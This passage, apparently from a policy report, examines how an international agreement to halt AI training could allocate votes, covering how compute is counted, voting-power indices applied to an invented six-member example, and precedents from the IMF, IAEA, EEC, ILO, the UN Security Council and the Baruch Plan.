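Britain and the Netherlands told the judges that the Assembly could decide for itself, based on the realities, which countries were ship-owning nations. The Court disagreed because the Convention required that eight members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, and this requirement would mean nothing if the Assembly could vote any of them out. The drafting history supported the Court's reading. An early draft gave the countries with the largest fleets nine of twelve seats. India objected that countries without many ships also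 had a stake in safety, and the negotiators settled on eight of fourteen, which still left the largest ship-owning nations in control.

The judges then had to choose a measure. Norway had suggested starting with the tonnage under a country's flag, subtracting foreign-owned ships, and adding ships that the country's nationals owned under other flags. The Court thought it unlikely that the drafters had meant this, since the nationality of shareholders would be "difficult to catalogue, to ascertain and to measure". It noted that the British delegate had himself called such an inquiry unnecessarily complicated. Registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application". The organisation had already used it to decide when the Convention came into force, to choose two members of its Council and to set members' dues.

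Some states had also argued that a flag should count only if there was a genuine link between the ship and the country. The Court held that this was irrelevant because registration decided the matter. By nine votes to five, it found that the Assembly had not formed the committee as the Convention required. One of the dissenters, Judge Moreno Quintana, thought ownership mattered more than registration because it reflected economic reality.

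The opinion concerns one treaty, and the committee could only recommend rules. But it suggests what might happen if a halt agreement allocated votes by "a state's compute" without defining the term. A government that lost votes would go to court, and the judges would probably prefer a measure that officials could read off an existing list. They would also look at how the members had used the term elsewhere in the agreement. If the members had divided inspection costs by the location of data centres, for example, they would find it hard to argue later that votes should follow ownership.

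### Flags of convenience for data centres

Location is a better measure for chips than the flag is for ships, because the state that hosts a data centre can inspect it or cut its power, whereas a ship registered in Liberia may never go there. The Court gave weight to practical authority when it observed that safety rules need the cooperation of states with jurisdiction over much of the world's tonnage.

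The nearest equivalent of a ship's flag is the registration of the company that owns the chips. Under the owner rule, an American cloud company could transfer its chips to a subsidiary in a small state that promised to vote for resuming training. The machines would stay in Virginia under the same managers, but the small state would have the votes and could charge a fee for this, as ship registries do.

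A location rule would make the same arrangement slower and more expensive, but still possible. A country could offer land, cheap electricity and little scrutiny, collect the votes, and depend on its foreign tenants for the income. The Gulf states already have the economic side of this arrangement. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia as becoming an "AI landlord", which owns the building and provides the power while the tenant brings the chips, models and customers. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 is to build a 5-gigawatt campus and operate it with several American companies. A location rule would count all of that campus's compute towards the Emirates, while a rule based on the ultimate parent company would count much of it towards the United States.

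The share of votes at stake is small for now. *Compute Forecast* estimates that AI compute worldwide will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031, so the campus in the Emirates would be a little over 1% of the total if its backers finish it. Large announced projects in six countries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, add up to almost 24 gigawatts, or about 6.5%. That share could still decide a close vote, and the companies could choose host countries with the vote in mind.

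Fees could make such arrangements less attractive. In the maritime organisation, states with large registered fleets paid the largest dues, so the tonnage that supported Liberia's claim to a seat also raised its dues. If a halt agreement set members' inspection fees by the same count as their votes, a host would have to pay for votes that mainly served its tenants, or get the tenants to pay.

### Splitting, testing or negotiating the count

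Members could divide each data centre's compute between states. If half counted towards the host and half towards the home country of the owner's ultimate parent company, Malaysia and the United States would each get 50,000 H100-equivalents in the example above. A company that moved its headquarters or its machines would then shift only half as many votes. Averaging the national figures by location and by owner would give the United States about 76% of the total and China between 7% and 10%, depending on smuggled chips. Members would still need reliable data on both location and ownership, and would face the disputes about both. Adding the customer as a third claimant would also require data on how much compute each country's customers use, which nobody knows.

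A rule based on effective control would assign compute to whichever state can shut it down. This fits the purpose of a halt better than any rule based on ownership, because members want to know who can keep chips from being misused. They could test a state's control by asking its government to shut down a site at short notice while inspectors watch. The rule would probably favour the United States, whose share would be around 81% if it controls the 72% of compute on its own soil and about half of the compute located in neither the United States nor China.

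Control can also be a matter of degree. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim brings real control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates. To strengthen their control, many host governments now insist on full operational control of cloud services, and some on majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. In the Malaysian example, both governments could pass a shutdown test at the same time, so the treaty would have to specify which of them counts, or count them equally.

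The simplest remedy is to negotiate the weights and write them into the treaty. Nobody would need to trace shareholders or convert chips into H100-equivalents, and a case like Liberia's could not arise, because the text would name each state's share. But the numbers would soon be out of date. The five largest American owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The members could make the weights expire after a few years, but a state whose share of compute had fallen would have the same reason to obstruct new weights as the countries that hold too much of the IMF's quota.

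If votes must follow compute at all, location is probably the best starting point. Inspectors have to find the chips anyway, moving a data centre takes years, and enforcement requires the host country's cooperation. Giving half the credit to the parent company's home country would weaken the incentive to seek out friendly host countries. For the few very large campuses that several states finance, operate and use, the members could agree how to divide the credit when construction begins, before anyone knows which way a vote on the halt will go.

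## Why a share of votes is not a share of influence

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence, however the members of a halt agreement count compute. The standard example is Luxembourg under the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, which took effect in 1958. The treaty gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

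A second rule in the treaty was slightly better for Luxembourg. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. In other cases, at least four countries also had to vote yes. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could be the fourth country they needed.

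When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Communities in 1973, Luxembourg received 2 of the 58 votes in the Council, according to CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it gained some power under the Commission rule, where it previously had none. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, attribute this and two later gains mostly to blunders in setting the weights.

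### Counting swings

The British scientist Lionel Penrose found a way to measure voting power in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently rediscovered it in 1965. Their method considers all 2ⁿ ways that n members can vote yes or no. The members who vote yes are called a coalition, even if they have no agreement with each other, and the coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member of a winning coalition has a swing if the coalition would lose without that member's votes.

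Let ηᵢ be the number of swings that member i has. The other members can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so:

Penrose measure of member i = ηᵢ ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

A member's influence can be measured by the probability that it decides the result if all the others vote by tossing a coin. In the 1958 Council, this was 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg. Luxembourg was still on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, but only by luck, while France was on the winning side in 42.

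The Banzhaf index, also called the Penrose–Banzhaf index, turns the same swings into shares that add up to 100%:

Banzhaf index of member i = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

These shares compare members under one rule, and Felsenthal and Machover warn that they can mislead when the rule changes. If three members have one vote each, each member's share of the power is a third under both majority rule and unanimity. But each member decides the result half the time under majority rule and only a quarter of the time under unanimity.

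### Six members vote on ending a halt

Suppose a halt agreement has six members with 100 votes in total: the United States has 50, China 20, the European Union 12, the Gulf states 8, Japan 6 and India 4. The EU votes as one member, and so do the Gulf states. The numbers are invented. Ending the halt requires 70 votes.

The other five members have only 50 votes between them, so no proposal can pass without the United States. It needs 20 more votes, and China alone can supply them. If the United States and China both vote yes, the proposal passes in all 16 combinations of the other four members' votes. If China votes no, the proposal passes in only five:

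| Members voting yes | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| US, EU, Gulf states | 70 | US, EU, Gulf states |
| US, EU, Gulf states, Japan | 76 | US, EU, Gulf states |
| US, EU, Gulf states, India | 74 | US, EU, Gulf states |
| US, EU, Japan, India | 72 | US, EU, Japan, India |
| US, EU, Gulf states, Japan, India | 80 | US, EU |

So 21 of the 64 coalitions are winning. The United States has a swing in all of them. China belongs to 16 but has a swing in only 11, because the proposal would pass without it in the other five. The smaller members have swings only in the coalitions in the table: five for the EU, three for the Gulf states, and one each for Japan and India. The total is 42 swings, so the United States has 21/42, or 50%, of the power.

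The same count at thresholds of 51 and 85 gives very different results. The table shows each member's swings, with its Banzhaf index in brackets.

| Member | Votes | Threshold 51 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 31 (86.1%) | 21 (50.0%) | 8 (28.6%) |
| China | 20 | 1 (2.8%) | 11 (26.2%) | 8 (28.6%) |
| European Union | 12 | 1 (2.8%) | 5 (11.9%) | 6 (21.4%) |
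| Gulf states | 8 | 1 (2.8%) | 3 (7.1%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| Japan | 6 | 1 (2.8%) | 1 (2.4%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| India | 4 | 1 (2.8%) | 1 (2.4%) | 2 (7.1%) |

At a threshold of 51 votes, China's 20 votes are worth no more than India's 4. The United States needs only one partner, which can be any other member. China's vote changes the result only when the United States votes yes and everyone else votes no, and the same is true of India's. At a threshold of 85, China has as much power as the United States, although it has fewer than half as many votes. Without China the other members have only 80 votes, and without the United States they have even fewer, so both countries have a veto.

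If the United States had 51 votes instead of 50, it could end the halt alone at the lowest threshold, and the other five would have no swings. The United States holds most of the world's compute, so weighting votes by compute would give it more than half of them. Under a simple majority it would then decide alone, and every other country would be in Luxembourg's position, with votes that could never change the result.

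In ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, the EU has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, according to Forethought. If a simple majority were enough, the EU could pass a proposal with very little help. But many decisions must be unanimous, including those on the budget and the admission of new members. On these, the EU's extra votes give it no advantage.

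### Influence over a decision or a share of a prize

The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another index in 1954. It can be calculated by imagining that the members join the yes side one at a time, in random order. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its votes are the ones that reach the threshold:

Shapley–Shubik index of member i = sum, over all of i's swings, of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

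Here s is the number of other members voting yes in that swing, and s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. The formula gives more weight to swings in very small or very large coalitions than to swings in mid-sized ones. At a threshold of 70, it gives the United States 60% of the power, China 21.7%, the EU 10%, the Gulf states 5%, and Japan and India 1.7% each. The United States' share is 10 percentage points higher than its Banzhaf index for the same votes and threshold.

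Felsenthal and Machover explain that the two indices measure different things. Shapley and Shubik treated a vote as a contest for a fixed prize, which the winners divide among themselves, and their index estimates each member's share. Penrose measured each member's influence over whether a proposal passes. The sociologist James Coleman objected to treating votes as contests for a prize because most votes commit a group to an action, and the winners can't divide its consequences at will.

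Coleman's objection applies to a halt because, if training resumes and goes badly, the governments that voted no suffer too. The Penrose–Banzhaf approach is therefore the better starting point. The Shapley–Shubik index would become more relevant if governments traded their votes for money or access to chips, since they would then have something to divide.

### The power to start and the power to prevent

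Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated two kinds of power that the Penrose measure combines. He also measured how easily the group as a whole can act. If W is the number of winning coalitions, the three measures are:

Power of the group to act = W ÷ 2ⁿ

Power of member i to prevent action = ηᵢ ÷ W

Power of member i to initiate action = ηᵢ ÷ (2ⁿ − W)

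The power to prevent is the share of successful votes that would fail if member i changed from yes to no. The power to initiate is the share of failed votes that would succeed if it changed from no to yes. In the six-member example they are:

| Threshold | Power of the group to act | US: prevent / initiate | China: prevent / initiate | India: prevent / initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 48% | 100% / 94% | 3% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
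| 70 | 33% | 100% / 49% | 52% / 26% | 5% / 2% |
| 85 | 13% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% | 25% / 4% |

If the halt continues by default, a government that wants to keep it needs only the power to prevent its end, while one that wants to resume training needs the power to initiate, which even a large member may have little of. When the threshold rises from 51 to 85, China's power to prevent an end to the halt rises from 3% to 100%, but its power to initiate one rises only from 3% to 14%.

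The Banzhaf index does not show this difference. As the threshold rises, the American index falls from 86% to 29%. An American government that feared a premature end to the halt would still lose nothing, because it could block the proposal at every threshold, but one eager to resume would lose a great deal. If the halt lapsed by default, the reverse would be true.

A low power to act can also make a body useless. Coleman found that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging the Council made this worse. If a halt continues by default, its members may want some immobility, but they would have to accept that they might be unable to end the halt even after the danger had passed.

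### Power in the IMF

The economist Dennis Leech applied these measures to the IMF. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, used the votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55% and Japan 6.30%. His results for the Board of Governors were:

| Threshold | US share of power (Banzhaf) | Japan's share of power (Banzhaf) | Power of the IMF to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
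|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| 70% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% |
| 85% | 3.57% | 3.57% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% |

Under a simple majority, the United States' share of power was considerably larger than its share of votes, and every other member's was slightly smaller. With an 85% threshold, the United States had a veto but almost no ability to get its own proposals passed. Only about one in 80,000 possible ways of voting produces a decision at that threshold.

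When the IMF was being planned in 1943, the Americans wanted a threshold of 80% for major decisions so that they could block what they disliked. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, warned that the rule would limit their power to obtain changes as much as it increased their power to block them. Leech agrees with him and advises the United States to support simple majorities if it wants more influence. That advice suits a lender that has to act, but a government whose main concern was to stop others from ending a halt too early could reasonably prefer the veto.

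Newer figures show the same pattern. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) finds that the United States, with 16.49% of the votes, has 23.26% of the power at a threshold of 50%. At 85% it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany. Members' power is closest to their share of the votes at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on how she measures the gap. At 58%, the United States has 16.94% of the power.

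No single threshold makes members' power match their share of the votes for every set of weights. In the six-member example, 70 gives a much better match than 51 or 85. Negotiators who want a close match would have to recalculate the threshold whenever the weights changed, so a halt agreement that updated its members' compute figures every year would need a new threshold almost every year.

Negotiators could instead keep the threshold and adjust the votes. Leech calculated the votes that would have given each IMF member power equal to its existing share. The United States would have needed about 14% of the votes under a simple majority and almost 70% at the 85% threshold. Negotiators would struggle to defend such numbers in public. A member can even gain power when its share of the votes falls. Petróczy cites a study of an earlier IMF reform that cut the voting weight of 38 countries yet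 increased their power.

### Equal influence for people

Penrose also considered how to give citizens of different countries equal influence. Imagine that each government votes as most of its citizens wish. One citizen's vote decides the government's position only if the other citizens split evenly. If all n citizens toss coins, the probability of this is approximately:

√(2 ÷ (π × n))

If one country has 100 times as many people as another, each of its citizens is a tenth as likely to decide the national position. Its government needs ten times as much power in the international vote to give each citizen equal influence. Penrose's square-root rule therefore says that a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

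The rule would greatly change the six-member example. The table uses rounded populations of 1,450 million for India, 1,400 million for China, 450 million for the EU, 340 million for the United States, 120 million for Japan and 60 million for the Gulf states.

| Member | Share by compute (invented) | Share by population | Share by square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
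| China | 20% | 36.6% | 28.0% |
| European Union | 12% | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| Gulf states | 8% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Japan | 6% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| India | 4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |

India's share would be seven times as large as under a vote by compute, and the American share would fall by almost three-quarters. But Penrose's argument assumes that governments follow a majority of their citizens, so it is hard to apply to China or the Gulf monarchies, where citizens do not choose the government in competitive national elections.

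The coin-toss assumption fits poorly even in democracies. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested it on real elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If votes were independent coin tosses, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with four times as many voters would typically have margins half as wide. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, such a state's margins were only about a fifth narrower. The researchers found that the number of voters had a similarly weak effect on margins in elections to Congress and state legislatures, and in European national elections.

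Their explanation is that voters shift together. A recession or a scandal can turn a whole country against a party, so large electorates do not produce the near-ties that coin tosses would. When the researchers removed national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts at random between states, the square-root pattern appeared almost exactly. In the real data, a voter's chance of being decisive fell almost in proportion to the size of the electorate, so Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair. Under that rule, India and China would together have about three-quarters of the votes in the six-member example.

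### Do the indices measure anything real?

A voting power index also treats governments as if they voted at random. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that an index that ignores what members want cannot explain what they decide. In a passage quoted by Leech, they wrote that the method had "generated no analytic leverage" over decisions in the EU. The objection matters for a halt because members' positions would often be known in advance. If China has promised to vote against resumption, it makes little sense to count coalitions in which China votes in favor.

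The IMF's record supports the critics on prediction. If its members voted at random, an 85% majority would be almost impossible, yet they reached one in 2010 when they agreed to double their quotas. Members negotiate before they vote, and they share some interests.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices assess a rule and do not predict votes. In 1995 the EU gave each of its four largest members ten votes. This gave them equal power under the rule, but it was not meant to make their diplomats equally skilful or their wishes equally easy to satisfy, and it did not. Equality before the law similarly gives people equal rights without making them equally successful. Measuring that part of the members' power means leaving out everything else about them. Coleman had likewise written that his analysis was no basis for predicting behaviour, although it could be useful to those who make predictions.

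Researchers have tried to include countries' preferences in measures of voting power. Petróczy describes a study that took account of which IMF members were likely to cooperate, based on their political and economic ties and their location. By its measure, the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States at the 85% threshold. Such a result depends on relations between countries at the time. A halt might last for decades, and American and Chinese views on resuming training could change several times in that period, so it would be unwise to base permanent voting weights on the views of the governments that signed.

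For the design of a treaty, Felsenthal and Machover therefore have the better argument, but not every number is equally reliable. Negotiators can rely on the findings that a member without a single swing has no voting power and that a member with a veto can block a decision, because both hold however likely each coalition is. A figure such as China's 26.2% at a threshold of 70 is less reliable because it depends on treating all coalitions as equally likely.

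### When members take sides

Negotiators can also test a rule by assuming how particular members will vote. Suppose the United States wants to end the halt and China is certain to vote no. At a threshold of 51, the United States needs only one of the other four members, so the proposal passes in 15 of the 16 ways those four could vote, but at a threshold of 85 it always fails.

At a threshold of 70 votes, the proposal passes in five of the 16 cases, and the EU votes yes in all five. China's opposition thus gives the EU a veto that it does not have when the two great powers agree. The EU would decide the result in five of the eight ways that the Gulf states, Japan and India could vote. Across all 32 ways that the other five members could vote, it decides the result in only five. The United States and China together have exactly 70 votes, so the four smaller members have influence at this threshold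 only when those two disagree, and a private deal between Washington and Beijing would settle the result.

Alliances change the example in another way. Suppose the United States, the EU and Japan agree always to vote together. Their bloc has 68 votes, with these effects:

- At 51, the bloc decides alone, and China, the Gulf states and India have no power.
- At 70, the bloc needs one partner, and India's 4 votes are as useful to it as China's 20. China's chance of deciding the result falls from 34% to 12.5%, while India's rises from 3% to 12.5%, although India has not joined anything.
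- At 85, the bloc and China each have a veto and can pass a proposal together. The Gulf states and India have no power, and the result is the same as if the treaty had required the consent of the bloc and China.

The allies' gain depends on how they decide among themselves. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* analyses a historical parallel in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg vote as a bloc and any two of them can decide the bloc's position. Luxembourg's chance of deciding a Council vote then rises from zero to 3/16, the same as that of each of its two larger partners.

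If the American bloc used the same two-out-of-three rule at a threshold of 70, each of its members would decide the final result 44% of the time, up from 16% for the EU and 3% for Japan. The United States would fall from 66% to 44% and could have to vote against its own wishes, so it would probably insist on counting votes by compute inside the bloc as well. It would then have 50 of the bloc's 68 votes and decide the bloc's position alone, and the EU and Japan would have given up their influence.

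## Seats and vetoes reserved for advanced or powerful states

A treaty can favour powerful states without giving them extra votes. It can guarantee them a place on the body that decides, or let each of them stop a decision alone. The position of the United States in three organisations shows how much these privileges differ:

| Body | Privilege | US share of the votes | Can the US stop a decision alone? |
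|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Reserved seat | 1 of 35 | No |
| IMF | Heavier vote | 16.49% | Only if the decision needs 85% |
| UN Security Council | Reserved seat and veto | 1 of 15 | Yes, except on procedure |

A government with a reserved seat can see the papers, speak and bargain, but it can still lose the vote. If a halt agreement gave them only reserved seats, the other members could lift or keep the halt against the frontier states' wishes.

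### How the IAEA fills its Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It has about 180 members, of which 35 sit on its Board of Governors. Article VI of the Statute of the IAEA fills the Board in three steps:

1. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as uranium.
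2. It then looks at eight regions, from North America to the Far East. If a region contains none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. Three regions currently need this, which makes 13 designated members.
3. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22, mostly by fixed regional numbers.

Designated members serve for one year and can return every year. Elected members serve for two, and most of them cannot stand again immediately.

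Each of the 35 board members has one vote, so Honduras, which won a seat in September 2026 according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), has as many votes as the United States. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the 22 elected members could outvote all 13 designated ones. The budget needs two-thirds, or 24 votes if everyone takes part, so the designated members can block a budget proposal if they vote together.

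### Who judges which states are "most advanced"

States with designated seats help choose the next holders, because they sit on the outgoing Board. Mayhew's (2026) history of the Board, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, draws on the IAEA's archives and quotes an American description of the result in 1969: "11 de facto permanent members".

The Statute does not define "most advanced". During the 1956 negotiations, Egypt argued that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it, but the final text does not require proof. The Board tried to weigh evidence in 1962, when Argentina challenged Brazil for the Latin American seat. Three experts examined both programmes and found no sufficient basis for ranking one above the other. The two countries had meanwhile agreed to take turns in the seat, with the other taking one of the region's elected seats.

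Later attempts to write a formula failed. A working group in 1988 considered six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capacity and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. Another group began work on criteria in 1995. According to Mayhew, it found fair support for a list of indicators but could not agree how much each should count, and nobody has tried anything comparable since.

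States have filled the gap by custom. In the early 1980s, for example, Belgium, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland agreed to rotate one designated seat among themselves. Italy abandoned nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and Sweden decided to phase it out, but the rotation continued.

### South Africa loses its seat to Egypt

The most direct test of the criterion came in Africa. South Africa, which mined uranium and had by far the strongest nuclear programme on the continent, had held a designated seat since 1957. While Africa and the Middle East formed a single region, its only credible rival was Israel, which the Arab members would not accept. An amendment that took effect in 1973 moved the Middle East into another region and made it possible to designate a different African state.

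In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's designation. In the resolution (IAEA, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976), the Conference condemned apartheid and pointed out that South Africa had no nuclear co-operation with the rest of the continent, but did not claim that any other African country was more advanced.

South Africa replied the same day. The IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) argued that the Statute allowed only three considerations: nuclear technology, production of source materials and geography. The delegate warned that the Agency would risk destroying itself if it ignored its Statute.

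In June 1977 the Board chose Egypt by 19 votes to 13, with one abstention. Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium. It already held an elected seat, so the General Conference had to elect another country to fill that seat, as the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977) explains. South Africa returned in 1995, after apartheid ended, with Egypt's agreement.

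South Africa lost, although its reading of the Statute was better. The Statute does not test how well a government represents its people or its region, so the majority applied a political standard and recorded the result as a technical decision. The decision can still be defended, because a regional seat is partly a matter of representation and a government that excluded most of its own people represented Africa poorly. The delegate's warning proved wrong, since the Agency survived.

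The criterion is sometimes stronger. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the European Union (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, was violating another member's territory, but acknowledged that the year's designations rested on Article VI. Russia kept its seat. Denying that Russia is one of the world's leading nuclear states is far harder than replacing South Africa as a regional leader was, and Russia has more allies than South Africa had. A technical criterion probably best protects the states that need it least, those with an obvious lead.

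### Room for China, but not for Africa

In 1984 the Board agreed, unanimously and without discussion, to raise the number of globally advanced members so that China, which had just joined, could have a designated seat. China took its seat at once, although the amendment did not come into force until 1990.

By then, African and Asian countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. In 1977 Africa had 25 of the IAEA's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the Board's seats. Western governments replied that a larger Board would be less efficient, and the United States wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography.

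In 1999, the General Conference finally approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment is not yet in force because two-thirds of the member states must accept it. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and 120 were needed. The number needed rises as more states join, and was 96 in 2007.

The amendment also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that places every member in a region. No such list exists, largely because of a dispute over where to put Israel. Mayhew counts 12 states that belong to no region and so cannot win an elected seat. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, was in this position for about 30 years until the Far East group admitted it in late 2025.

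A halt agreement with reserved seats could develop in the same way. Its members would have a strong reason to quickly give a seat to a new AI power that could wreck the halt, and much less reason to hurry for countries that a bad decision could harm but that couldn't wreck the halt themselves.

### Factories and ships

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 to set labour standards, reserves seats on its Governing Body for states with economic rather than technical weight. Ten of the 28 government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance". The other states elect the remaining 18.

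India was not among the eight states on the first list, and it protested, citing the size of its industrial workforce. The peace treaty that created the ILO gave the final decision to the Council of the League of Nations, and in 1922 the Council put India on the list, although Britain still ruled the country. India won because it could appeal to a body outside the group of states that already held the seats. Today the Governing Body decides, but only after an impartial committee has considered the question, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the full conference. The IAEA's Statute gives no comparable appeal to a state that is passed over.

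The International Maritime Organization divides the 40 seats on its Council by type of interest. Ten go to states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, ten to others with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and twenty to states with special interests in shipping, chosen so that every major region is represented. The Assembly elects all 40 members, and in December 2023 it did not re-elect Russia in the first group. Liberia, whose exclusion from a committee had led to the 1960 advisory opinion on ship-owning nations, won a seat in that group in the same election. Russia had less assurance of a seat under this system, in which qualified states must still win election, than under designation at the IAEA.

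### Five names in the UN Charter

Members of all these bodies can reapply their criteria, even if they do it badly, but the UN Charter of 1945 sets no criteria for permanent members of the Security Council to keep meeting. Article 23 simply names China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Communist government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991, but no other country has gained a permanent seat. An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so each of the five can block any amendment that would end its own privilege.

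The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. A Security Council decision on anything except procedure needs nine of the 15 votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass, so only a vote against counts as a veto. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto, and the other states insisted on requiring a larger majority.

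Penrose's method, which treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, shows how much more power a veto gives than a seat alone. The 15 members of the UN Security Council can vote in 32,768 combinations, of which 848 pass a resolution. A permanent member could defeat all 848 by changing its vote, while an elected member could defeat only 84 (about 10%). But a permanent member could make only 2.7% of the failing combinations pass by changing its vote, because the other four permanent members must also vote yes.

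The Article also requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. This rule does not cover sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons ran into this difficulty within a year. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material, and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up in stages once the controls worked.

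Baruch wanted any country that broke the rules to be punished without fail. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission. He proposed removing the veto only in such cases.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty banning atomic weapons first, existing bombs destroyed within three months, and no change to the veto. Moscow had reason to distrust the American version because most UN members then sided with the United States, which could expect to win votes on punishment while it still had its bombs. By giving up the veto, the Soviet Union would have lost its one sure defence against that majority.

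The American argument also had merit, because a country that could veto its own punishment would not be deterred by it. But Dean Acheson, who had led the work on an earlier version of the plan, thought the punishment clause useless and dangerous, because a great power could be punished only by war. In December the Commission approved the American approach by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. By the time the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, after what Mayhew calls six years of "near fruitless debate", the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

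The veto was only one cause of the failure, because the two governments also disagreed about inspection and about who should disarm first. But their dispute shows that a halt agreement would have to specify which decisions a veto covers. If the halt continues by default, a government that vetoes ending it leaves everyone under the existing rule, while a government that vetoes punishment can train a forbidden model itself and keep its privileges. A treaty that simply gave frontier states "a veto" would grant both powers.

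Negotiators could allow a veto over lifting the halt and make an accused state abstain when the others decide whether it has cheated. This would extend the Charter's abstention rule to the cases the great powers excluded from it. Those powers would probably resist again, and Acheson's objection would remain, but a formal finding of a violation would at least let other countries cut off chip supplies without the offender's permission.

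### A seat for states "most advanced in AI"

The IAEA's method translates easily into a clause for a halt agreement. The following version is an illustration:

> Each year the outgoing Council shall designate the six parties most advanced in artificial intelligence, and the most advanced party in any region that has none of the six. The Assembly of all parties shall elect twelve others. Each Council member shall have one vote.

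This clause avoids some of the problems of weighting votes by compute. The Council needs only a ranking, so an error of a million H100-equivalents matters only if it changes which state ranks sixth or leads a region. The United States would have one vote whether it held 72% of the world's compute or 80%. But the ranking depends on what "advanced" means, as three kinds of state show.

Malaysia hosts large foreign data centres but has no leading AI developer. It would have little chance of a seat if the Council judged countries by their models, but it might lead its region if the Council counted chips by location. Its claim to a seat would be fair, since the halt would depend on its willingness to police those data centres.

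The opposite case is a small country with one leading developer that rents chips in other countries. It could qualify for a seat on the quality of its models, although its government would have almost no machines to switch off. It could also lose the seat within a year, without changing its own policy, if a foreign company bought the developer or the best researchers moved away.

The Netherlands has no leading AI developer and few chips, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under comparable export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government that controls one of these steps could do more to enforce a halt than most countries with their own models, but the clause as drafted would probably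 exclude it.

The clause could add "including the production of AI chips and the machines that make them", as the IAEA's clause includes the production of source materials. The Council would then have to decide how good a state's AI models must be to count as much as another state's lithography monopoly. The IAEA's experts failed at this kind of weighting. Separate groups of seats for developers, hosts and suppliers, following the maritime pattern, would avoid the comparison.

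However, the negotiators should not name the suppliers. Under the IAEA's first Statute, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal rotated through two seats for producers of source materials. Belgium's claim to a seat was based on uranium from the Congo. The Congo became independent in 1960, but the Statute still named Belgium until 1973.

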